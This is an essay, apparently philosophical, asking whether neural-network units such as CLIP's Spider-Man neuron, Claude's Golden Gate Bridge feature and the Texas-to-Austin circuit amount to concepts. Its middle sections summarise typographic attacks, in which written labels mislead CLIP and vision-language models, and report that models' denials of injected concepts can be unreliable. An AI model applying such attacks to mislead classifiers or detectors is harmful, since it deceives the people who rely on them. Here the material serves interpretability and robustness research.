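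Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common but their spelling, so a disjunctive content may well be right for that neuron. For neurons like the Spider-Man one, the researchers prefer a looser content without any "or", something like a topic. They worry that the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to overinterpret them. But a broad enough topic can cover almost any set of responses, as with the supposed Jedi cell in the human hippocampus.

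### Theories of content

Several theories try to say which of a state's causes it represents, and so leave room for error.

Fred Dretske's theory, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), starts from the idea that smoke carries information about fire. A state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, but representations can, so representing must involve more than carrying information. Dretske's solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, was that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the thinker learned to use it. If a child's spider-state carries the information that a spider is present at the end of that period, and years later a clump of fluff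 sets it off, the child has misrepresented the fluff as a spider.

Fodor objected that this makes content depend on what happened to turn up during learning. If fluff would also have triggered the state during learning, the state only ever carried the information that either a spider or some fluff was present. CLIP's learning at least has a definite end, since its weights stop changing. But its training images must have included many of Spider-Man and probably many containing writing, so the neuron probably never carried the information that a spider was present.

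Fodor's own theory, which he set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined later, does without a learning period. A state represents spiders, and not fluff, if:

1. spiders cause the state;
2. fluff causes it too;
3. fluff causes it only because spiders do, and not the other way round.

Fluff triggers the child's spider-state because it looks like a spider. If spiders stopped triggering the state, fluff would too, but if the child learned to recognise fluff, spiders would still trigger it. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. For CLIP, the disjunction problem then becomes a question of what would happen to the neuron's other responses if it lost one of them.

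Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both appeal to biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. This function sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet, and a theory of misrepresentation needs a standard of that kind.

Millikan and Neander disagree about which function matters. The usual example is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, which in a pond is normally a fly. For Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), content depends on the systems that use the state. Snapping and digesting helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food, so the frog's state represents food. For Neander, whose fullest account is *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), content depends on what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to, which is something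 small, dark and moving. If an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the frog swallows it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's account but represented it correctly on Neander's.

### An apple called "iPod"

Goh and colleagues realised that because CLIP's neurons respond so strongly to writing, people might be able to fool it with handwritten words. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but when they attached a piece of paper reading "iPod", it classified the apple as an iPod, with near certainty according to the Alignment Newsletter. CLIP assigned 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat" for a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times.

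The researchers also measured how often such attacks work by adding words to 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The words changed about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. CLIP classified 95.4 per cent of the images as waste containers when "trash" was added, and 62.2 per cent as great white sharks when "shark" was added. Words that don't name the object worked less often. "Meow" led CLIP to classify 46.5 per cent of the images as Siamese cats, and "$$$" led it to classify 36.4 per cent as piggy banks.

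CLIP classifies a picture of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs are added to it. OpenAI traces this mistake to a "finance" neuron, which responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to "$$$", so the added dollar signs make it fire.

In a larger test, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (*SCAM*, 2026) took 1,162 photographs of hundreds of kinds of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a second version of each photograph with the word covered. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. OpenAI's CLIP RN50, a close relative of the network with the Spider-Man neuron, was right 97.8 per cent of the time when the word was covered and 36.6 per cent when it was visible. Guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 models of this general type, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on average when the word was visible.

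### Who or what is mistaken?

Calling a dog a piggy bank is wrong if the task is to name the animal or object in the picture. Whether the finance neuron was also wrong depends on what it represents. If it represents finance, it should fire in response to dollar signs, and the error comes later, when the network treats finance as evidence of a piggy bank. If it represents piggy banks, the neuron itself has misfired.

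Dretske's theory favours the first description. The neuron responds to money symbols as well as piggy banks, and probably did by the end of training, so it could have carried at most the information that the image had something to do with money. Neander's theory gives much the same result, because training shaped the encoder to respond to dollar signs, among other visible things.

Under Millikan's theory, the finance neuron's activity more readily counts as misrepresentation. The parts of CLIP that use this activity move the image's embedding towards captions about money, which improves the match only if the right caption is about money. The right caption for a photograph of a dog usually isn't about money, in which case the neuron has misrepresented the image.

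On Fodor's theory, the response to "$$$" is a mistake only if it depends on the response to piggy banks, and not the reverse. Part of the answer comes from experiments with attention heads, components of an image encoder that pass information from different parts of the image into a summary of the whole. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified late heads that respond mostly to writing and stopped them from passing on anything from the image itself. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on one set of photographs with misleading words rose from 45.6 to 75.8 per cent. On ordinary photographs, it fell only from 81.5 to 81.1 per cent.

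So the model can still recognize objects after losing much of its ability to read. Fodor's test also requires removing object recognition to see whether the responses to words disappear too. I would not expect them to, because writing and objects depend largely on different attention heads, though the experiment measured classifications and not the activity of single neurons. If neither response depends on the other, then under Fodor's theory the neuron has a disjunctive content, or two contents, and its response to "$$$" is correct.

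A defender of Fodor could correctly reply that "spider" activates the Spider-Man neuron only because English speakers use the word for spiders. But this dependence is part of the history of English. After training, CLIP could keep responding to the word even if it stopped responding to spiders.

It is also debatable whether the system as a whole has made a mistake. Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP may "know" that the picture shows an apple with a note on it, but give "iPod" the highest score because it is forced to choose a single label. He later reported that better captions greatly reduce the error. He also described an experiment by Stanislav Fort in which adding the *correct* label to each image raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37 to 100 per cent. Using writing as evidence is therefore usually sensible. The findings of Liu and colleagues suggest that Shah was right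 that CLIP still has information about the object.

But asking a more precise question doesn't always help. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink. CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8 per cent of the time, but when the captions were about the colour of the ink, it was right only about 20 per cent of the time. With scrambled, meaningless words, about 78 per cent of its answers matched the ink, so CLIP evidently registers colour, but a meaningful colour word tends to override it.

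People are also slower and less accurate at naming the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that children who can't yet read show little of this interference. Nobody concludes from the interference that literate adults lack the concept of blue. CLIP makes errors far more often, perhaps partly because it can't take longer over a hard image, but the errors alone don't show that it lacks a concept either.

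### Does training give a neuron a function?

Millikan's and Neander's conclusions assume that CLIP's neurons have functions. This can be questioned because nobody designed the Spider-Man neuron and it has no ancestors. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is similar enough to natural selection to satisfy theories of this kind, and the same argument can be made for CLIP. Each training step changes every weight in whichever direction reduces the loss. The neuron responds to spiders because doing so helped CLIP match images with captions during training, just as animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors.

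One objection is that natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce, whereas training adjusts a single network. This matters for Millikan, who bases the simplest functions on copying, but less so if, as the philosopher Justin Garson has argued, a process can give something a function by retaining it over alternatives because of what it does. I find Garson's broader view more plausible, since appeals to selection were meant to explain why a thing is there, and training explains that. But some of a neuron's responses may be side effects that never reduced the loss, like the noise of the heart. Researchers would have to study the neuron during training to find out whether its response to "$$$" is one of them.

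A more serious difficulty is determining what the encoder's function is. Training rewarded CLIP for matching images with their captions, whether or not the captions named the object in the picture. If training images with "iPod" written on them mostly had captions about iPods, then responding to the written word was part of what the encoder was supposed to do. Its function would depend on what the training images were like.

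The results of Westerhoff and colleagues fit this. They compared encoders with the same design but ten different sets of training data, and accuracy on the photographs with sticky notes ranged from 68 to 92 per cent. One of these sets was a selection from another, made by using one of OpenAI's CLIP models to pick the image–caption pairs that matched best. Accuracy was 71 per cent with the selected data and 89 per cent with the full set. Presumably the selection favoured images that contained the words of their captions, which made writing a better guide to the caption. If so, neurons in two networks could respond to the same things and still have different functions, and a researcher would need to know about the training data to tell which responses were mistakes.

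### Repairs and current models

Larger systems that combine an image encoder with a language model are often less vulnerable. In the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, the visible sticky notes reduced GPT-4o's accuracy only from 99.5 to 96.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 99.3 to 91.1 per cent. LLaVA 13B, an open model that uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, fell from 98.9 to 58.0 per cent. A version with the same image encoder but a much larger language model fell to 84.9 per cent. A good language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness.

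Repairs can reduce the weakness where it remains. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off word-reading heads also helps several larger vision-language models answer questions about images with misleading text. This requires access to the inside of the model, but the method in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) does not. It replaces the suspicious text first with one irrelevant word and then with another, and accepts the model's new answer only if it is the same both times. Across four models, this corrected 68 to 75 per cent of the errors the attacks had caused.

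In preliminary tests on two of these models, Lu and colleagues also changed how the misleading text looked, or changed or removed its meaning. Accuracy was 57 per cent with the original text, 65 per cent with a changed appearance, 87 per cent with a changed meaning and 89 per cent for images without any added text. These models therefore respond mostly to what the words mean, as one would expect if pictures and writing lead to shared representations.

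More recent models can still be misled when the image is ambiguous. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. A false one-word label reversed 19 to 61 per cent of the models' initially correct judgements, depending on the model and the images. Random words reversed fewer than 10 per cent. Detecting AI-generated images is harder than recognising an apple, and both models already missed around half or more of the fakes, so it is less surprising that a label could sway them.

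Some labels affected the models' judgements more than others. Lee and colleagues also added file paths implying that an image was real or fake. Paths implying a fake reversed at least 95 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct judgements about real photographs, but paths implying a real photograph reversed only about 14 per cent of its correct judgements about fakes. The model could presumably read both kinds of path equally well, so the difference must come from how it used them.

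## The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known cross-modal unit in a language model is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, it responds to text as well as images. Templeton and colleagues, who found the feature, also changed its activity to see how the model's answers would change. This makes it a good case for testing the requirement that a system put a representation to causal use.

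### What makes it active

The feature comes from the largest of the three autoencoders, which has about 34 million features. To check that it was specific to the bridge, the researchers collected about 1,000 examples of text that activated it to different degrees. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored each example from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly picks out a reference to the bridge). Examples that activated the feature strongly consistently scored high. Weaker activity often came from text about similar bridges, other monuments or other San Francisco attractions.

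Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak responses. The strength of a response might represent how confident the model is that the text is about the bridge, in which case a weak response to Alcatraz is more like a tentative guess than a mistake. Weak responses might also come from interference from features in nearby directions, or from the autoencoder separating the features badly. The scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

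Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity, because there is no unbiased way to collect text about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It also ranked first for a photograph of the bridge, after they excluded features that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift. The next two features were for places in San Francisco and for San Francisco phone numbers.

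The autoencoder learned only from text, so nothing in its training rewarded it for grouping photographs of the bridge with descriptions of it. Claude itself must therefore produce similar activity for both. But the researchers chose their images by hand, so these results don't show how often the feature would miss the bridge in a photograph or respond to photographs without it.

### Turning it up

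To steer the model, the researchers split an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction leaves out. They set one feature's activity in the reconstruction to a chosen value $c$, then add the left-out part back unchanged. The result is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Steering moves the activation vector along the feature's direction without changing anything else. The researchers do this at every token, and the later layers then run as usual.

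When asked about its physical form, Claude normally explained that it didn't have one. With the bridge feature set to ten times its highest normal value, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz recount that Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a model steered this way, and it brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

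A less famous feature, which gave a more informative result, responds to the names of functions in computer code that add numbers, even if a function adds only by calling another function that does. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude what a piece of code that multiplied 1 by 2 would output. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, Claude explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs and answered 3, as you would expect from someone who had mistaken the function for addition but was otherwise reasoning normally. The bridge feature's effect was much cruder, because it changed Claude's answer to a question about physical form, which has nothing to do with bridges.

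### Same-tracking

Beckmann and Queloz begin their case for conceptual understanding in language models by explaining why a network trained to predict text would develop features like this one. A text might refer to the bridge by name, by its colour, or as San Francisco's most famous landmark, and what comes next often depends on facts about the bridge that hold however the text refers to it. The network can use these facts more easily if all the descriptions activate a single representation. By the same reasoning, the network will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions.

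They call what the feature does "same-tracking", a term from Ruth Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017). To same-track something is to treat information about it as information about one thing, even when it arrives in very different forms. Without this ability, a thinker couldn't combine what she learned on different occasions. For example, a driver who hears on the radio that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed can use the news only if she connects the name with the orange towers ahead of her.

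Same-tracking fails when someone treats two things as one, such as a person who takes identical twins for a single person, or one thing as two, such as a tourist who sees the bridge from opposite ends and thinks there are two bridges. Same-tracking doesn't require any particular method. On Millikan's view, someone who recognises the bridge by its shape and someone who recognises it by the sound of its foghorns can be tracking the same bridge. So the fact that Claude recognises the bridge mostly from patterns in text is not a reason to deny that Claude tracks it.

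The bridge feature clearly brings together different appearances of the bridge, but it is less clear whether the model uses it to combine *information* about the bridge. One could test this by telling the model in Greek that the bridge is closed, showing it a photograph of the bridge and asking whether one can drive across. If the model normally answered correctly but failed with the feature switched off, that would be good evidence that the feature does the job Millikan has in mind.

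### Does the model use the feature?

The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. Similarly, a feature that responds only to the bridge could carry information about the bridge that the model doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz therefore adopt a stricter requirement from Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026). To represent the bridge, a feature must help cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its tasks.

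Beckmann and Queloz take the steering experiment to show that the requirement is met, but the experiment supports only the first half of the requirement. The steered model gave a false answer to a question it normally gets right, so the experiment explains a failure. It shows that later layers turn activity in this direction into talk about the bridge, but not that they use that activity when the model correctly answers an ordinary question about the bridge.

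The researchers report that they usually had to set a feature to values outside the range they had observed to get interesting results, and that at around 100 times the observed maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. A critic could also object, then, that steering shows only how the model behaves in a state it would never normally enter.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that they need such high values because they change one feature at a time, whereas related features are normally active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for the names of landmarks. An extreme value for one feature may make up for the absence of the others. The critic also has to explain why the abnormal state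 produced an accurate description of this particular bridge. It is hard to explain this without admitting that the direction has some special connection with the bridge, even if its normal role is smaller than the steered answers suggest.

Switching features off is a better test of normal use, because zero is within a feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues did this with a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Claude correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival, the California feature made little difference, as expected if the model uses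 it only where California is relevant.

The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that other prompts gave less tidy results. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to meet the stricter requirement. An equivalent experiment for the bridge would be to switch off its feature and ask the model what colour the bridge is.

These experiments also suggest that how active a feature is says little about how much the model uses it. Across two prompts, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much switching it off affected the answer was only 0.12. The California feature had one of the largest effects on the answer but was only the 97th most active.

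### Misapplying a concept

Having a concept seems to require being able to misapply it. Beckmann and Queloz think language models can meet this condition in two ways. People can judge a model's uses of a word as correct or incorrect, which some philosophers consider sufficient. Alternatively, training may give a feature the function of representing the bridge, as it may give functions to CLIP's neurons. Responding to anything else would then be an error.

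They suggest that Claude's claim to be the bridge brings to mind this kind of misapplication. It's an odd example, though, because the researchers forced the feature on. If a surgeon makes a patient's leg kick by stimulating the brain, the patient hasn't mistimed a kick. Claude's answer was false, but the false activation behind it didn't come from Claude's own processing.

A better example of a mistake would be a strong response to a similar-looking bridge in a model that nobody was steering. The feature does respond to similar bridges, but only weakly. These responses may be appropriate if they indicate low confidence, so it isn't clear that the model has made a mistake.

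### Is the feature the concept?

Someone who identifies concepts with features has to say which autoencoder's features count. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Claude's concepts can't have multiplied, because it was the same model in all three cases.

One reply is that all three autoencoders describe the same part of activation space at different levels of detail. The directions of the split features lie close together, and people who have a concept of San Francisco usually have concepts of its neighbourhoods too. This reply seems right, but it means the vehicle of the concept is probably a group of related directions rather than a single feature. An even larger autoencoder might split the bridge feature into one for the bridge as a landmark and one for the bridge as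 a way to get to work.

The autoencoder's features also don't cover everything the model can represent. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether an autoencoder had a feature for a particular city, animal, food or chemical element depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. The researchers estimate that an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. A model could represent something that has no feature of its own by combining other features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. So failing to find a feature for something is weak evidence that the model has no concept of it.

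The autoencoder's reconstructions omit up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations. This does little to weaken the steering results, because steering leaves the missing part in place. It matters more when researchers switch a feature off. If the model could still describe the bridge afterwards, the information might have survived in the missing part or in other features.

A more radical doubt is whether autoencoders reveal anything that a network has learned. Beckmann and Queloz note the concern that features may be statistical artefacts, citing Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), who applied autoencoders to networks with random weights. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained networks, presumably because text itself has patterns that survive random processing. An interpretable label is therefore poor evidence of learning, but the evidence for the bridge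 feature goes well beyond its label. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to respond in the same way to the bridge's Chinese name, its Greek name and a photograph, and pushing its activity in some direction wouldn't make it describe a bridge.

### Unfamiliar categories

A network's features may be real without matching human concepts. Timo Freiesleben argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that networks can learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence is against individual units storing human concepts. He was writing mainly about neurons, and few of Claude's features correspond to a single neuron. In one sample, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

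But the features sometimes group things in unfamiliar ways. A feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also to wormholes and, weakly, to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. The California feature responds most strongly to text after the word "California", not to the word itself. A feature for backdoors in software also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. This grouping is sensible, but few people would have thought of it.

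This is a serious problem for claims about general concepts. If the transit feature represents ways through or across things, it is a mistake to say that Claude uses it to think about transport as such. The problem is less serious for the bridge. There is only one Golden Gate Bridge, and a feature that responds strongly to it and only weakly to anything else is unlikely to represent some alien category instead. A model could associate very strange things with the bridge and still be tracking the right object, because a bad conception of the bridge can still be a conception of it.

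### Asking the model

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 that tested whether several of Anthropic's models notice when researchers activate a concept inside them. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

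A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the result isn't just a general tendency to agree.

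In one of the failures, after an injection of the vector for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm". The vector evidently influenced the reply, but the model did not report it. At higher strengths, the model sometimes treated the concept as something in its surroundings, for example by claiming to see a speck of dust.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 words and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75 per cent were "apple". Wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into the answer, while at one layer correct ones came after about 43. When the researchers stopped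 the injection before the model began to answer, it still reported injections about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right word much less often.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and name the right concept only because steering makes them more likely to say the word. They also found that the reports are less trustworthy than a low rate of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer where this happened less, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time at one injection strength. It still reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some detection seems genuine.

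*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism in another open model, Gemma 3 27B, that mostly fits this picture. Certain late features push the model towards answering "no" by default. Unusual activity excites earlier features, which suppress the late ones and so allow a "yes". Different concepts excite different early features, so the process depends partly on content, but these early features all act on the same late ones. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

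A model's denials of injection are no more reliable than its guesses. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed the direction responsible for refusing requests, detection of injections rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7 per cent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues likewise found signs of detection in a model's internal probabilities even when the model denied any injection in its answers.

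### What the reports show about possession

A model's failure to notice an injected concept is poor evidence that it lacks the concept. A two-year-old can have the concept of a dog without being able to report that she is thinking about one, and adults are often wrong about what is influencing their thoughts. Reporting a thought also requires the concept of *thought*, and someone can think about bread without having that concept.

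Successful detection doesn't show much about whether the model has a concept either. Lindsey found that random vectors, if strong enough, made Claude report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. If a meaningless vector can produce the same report, the report can't show that the model has a concept of bread. Naming bread correctly is better evidence, but it is the same kind that steering already provided. It shows that activity in a certain direction makes the model talk about a certain thing.

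Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant, because it tests whether a model uses the content of a representation for something besides talking about it. He made Claude appear to have said "bread" in answer to an unrelated question, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally, Claude said the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Vectors for other words had less effect, and injecting the "bread" vector after the word appeared did not have a similar effect.

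To produce this pattern, the model must somehow compare its earlier activity with the word in its answer, and the comparison must depend on which concept the activity represents. This partly meets the demand for causal use, and does so at strengths well below those that made Claude claim to be a bridge. However, Lindsey took the vectors from text, so we don't know whether a photograph of bread would have made the model as likely to claim the word as its own.

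## Inference through a Texas feature

On some accounts, having a concept means, at least partly, being able to draw inferences with it. A feature that changed what a model writes about Texas but took no part in reasoning about Texas would then not be a concept of Texas. The best-known evidence that features do take part in inferences concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps by which the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

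### How an attribution graph works

Switching off one feature shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which other features it acts through. An attribution graph shows those intermediate steps for a single prompt. To make one, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a group of neurons and is trained to produce their output using a few active features. Theirs had 30 million features across all the model's layers.

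Putting the features in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model". It only approximates Claude, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. Each feature's direct influence on a later one is then a simple product. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and each unit of that activity adds $w_{s\to t}$ to the input of feature $t$, the contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

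$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

In an invented example, a Texas feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 2 to the input of a feature that promotes the answer "Austin". The researchers remove whatever has little effect on the answer and manually group features with related meanings.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Claude and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They settle the labels and groups before they see the results. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph, so changes in the answer are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published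 examples come from these successes, so they can't show how often Claude reasons in these ways.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to have relied partly on a memorised association and partly on two steps of reasoning.

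When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the ones for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then found Claude's California features by asking it about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacing the Texas features with those for something other than a US state sometimes worked too, but required a stronger intervention.

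This result is more informative than steering with the bridge feature, which made Claude talk about the bridge whatever the question was. The California features instead changed the answer to California's capital, because the rest of the prompt was about a state's capital. So later parts of the network can work out something further about whichever state's features are active.

### The opposite of "small"

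Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing relied on the same features in all three languages. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

The researchers could change each part of the question separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer. For the synonym edit, they had to set the features to about four times their activity in the original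 synonym prompt, so the usual worry about interventions at abnormal strengths applies here too.

Attribution graphs also can't show how the model gets from "opposite" to "large", which is the inference of most interest. This step seems to work by changing where the model's attention goes, and the graphs hold attention constant.

### A hand with six fingers

Both of these experiments used only text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the same approach to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that accepts images. They found features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning, mainly from about the twentieth of the model's 34 layers onwards. For a prompt that paired a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", they suppressed visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the answer changed to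 match. This is a cross-modal counterpart of the California swap, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers ran it on the replacement model and not on Gemma itself.

They also gave the model a picture of a hand with six fingers and asked how many fingers there were, and it answered five. In the graph, features for the look of a hand activate features for the number five, which promote that answer. The model rated "6" no more likely than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe the features for six as suppressed, but in the supplement they report finding no feature for six. They found features elsewhere that respond to groups of three objects, and suspect that the image encoder did not pass on the number of fingers. They report no intervention for this case, so their explanation is untested.

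The inference from "this is a hand" to "it has five fingers" is normally a good one, and anyone with the concept of a hand would be disposed to draw it. But people give it up when they count six. Gemma's failure suggests that having the concept requires recognising what would defeat the inference as well as being disposed to draw it. If the encoder left out the sixth finger, however, Gemma drew a reasonable conclusion from poor information, as a person might after a quick glance.

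The picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although it showed no shuttle and being Mars doesn't imply having a shuttle nearby. So a connection in an attribution graph may be a mere association.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that much everyday inference, such as the step from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet", is real inference and helps give words their meaning. He rejected the suggestion that such steps are either formal logic with an unstated premise or "activated associations which mimic inference". These steps are called material inferences. Another example is the inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh", which is good because of what "west" and "east" mean.

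Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, develops Sellars's idea with the example of a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts red things from others, just as iron sorts environments by rusting in some of them, but it doesn't understand that "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", implies "That's coloured" and rules out "That's green". For Brandom, a response expresses a concept only if it has a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. It follows that nobody can have just one concept, and that no unit could be a concept on its own, however selective its responses.

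Brandom's later paper *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (2007) distinguishes three strengths of this view. Weak inferentialism holds only that a sentence would mean something different if all its inferential connections were different, which hardly anyone denies. Hyperinferentialism holds that inferences between sentences settle meaning completely. Brandom accepts this for "and" but not for "red", because using "red" properly includes applying it to red things one sees. His own view, strong inferentialism, therefore counts the connection between the circumstances in which a concept applies and the consequences of applying it as part of the concept's meaning, even when these are perceptions or actions. For example, in a culture where white is the colour of death and people must shun whatever is associated with death, the link between seeing something white and avoiding it is part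 of what their word for white means.

The strong version suits cross-modal units well. Seeing a photograph of the bridge can be a circumstance of application, and saying that it is in San Francisco can be a consequence. The Texas features have something like this structure, with Dallas as the circumstance and Austin as the consequence. But Brandom means the inferences people *ought* to make. Someone who calls a ball red takes on a commitment that removes any entitlement to call it green. An attribution graph shows what a model does, but not whether the model has committed itself to anything. Evidence of commitment would have to come from how the whole system behaves in conversation, such as whether it defends a claim when challenged and withdraws it when the challenge succeeds.

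Ned Block offered a version without these norms in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). On his view, the functional role of a representation is its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, and in linking perception with action. He treated meaning as having two factors, this role and the representation's relation to the outside world. Beckmann and Queloz draw on the same tradition when they require a model to use a feature. Attribution graphs provide something close to the evidence needed to apply Block's theory, since they describe what causes a representation and what it causes. But a functional role also includes what the representation *would* do in other situations, and each graph covers only one prompt.

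Lindsey and colleagues give a good example of a feature with a broader role. It responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active for ordinary sums, tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In citations, Claude can predict the year of publication from the journal's volume number and founding year. In one citation, replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

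### Peacocke's possession conditions

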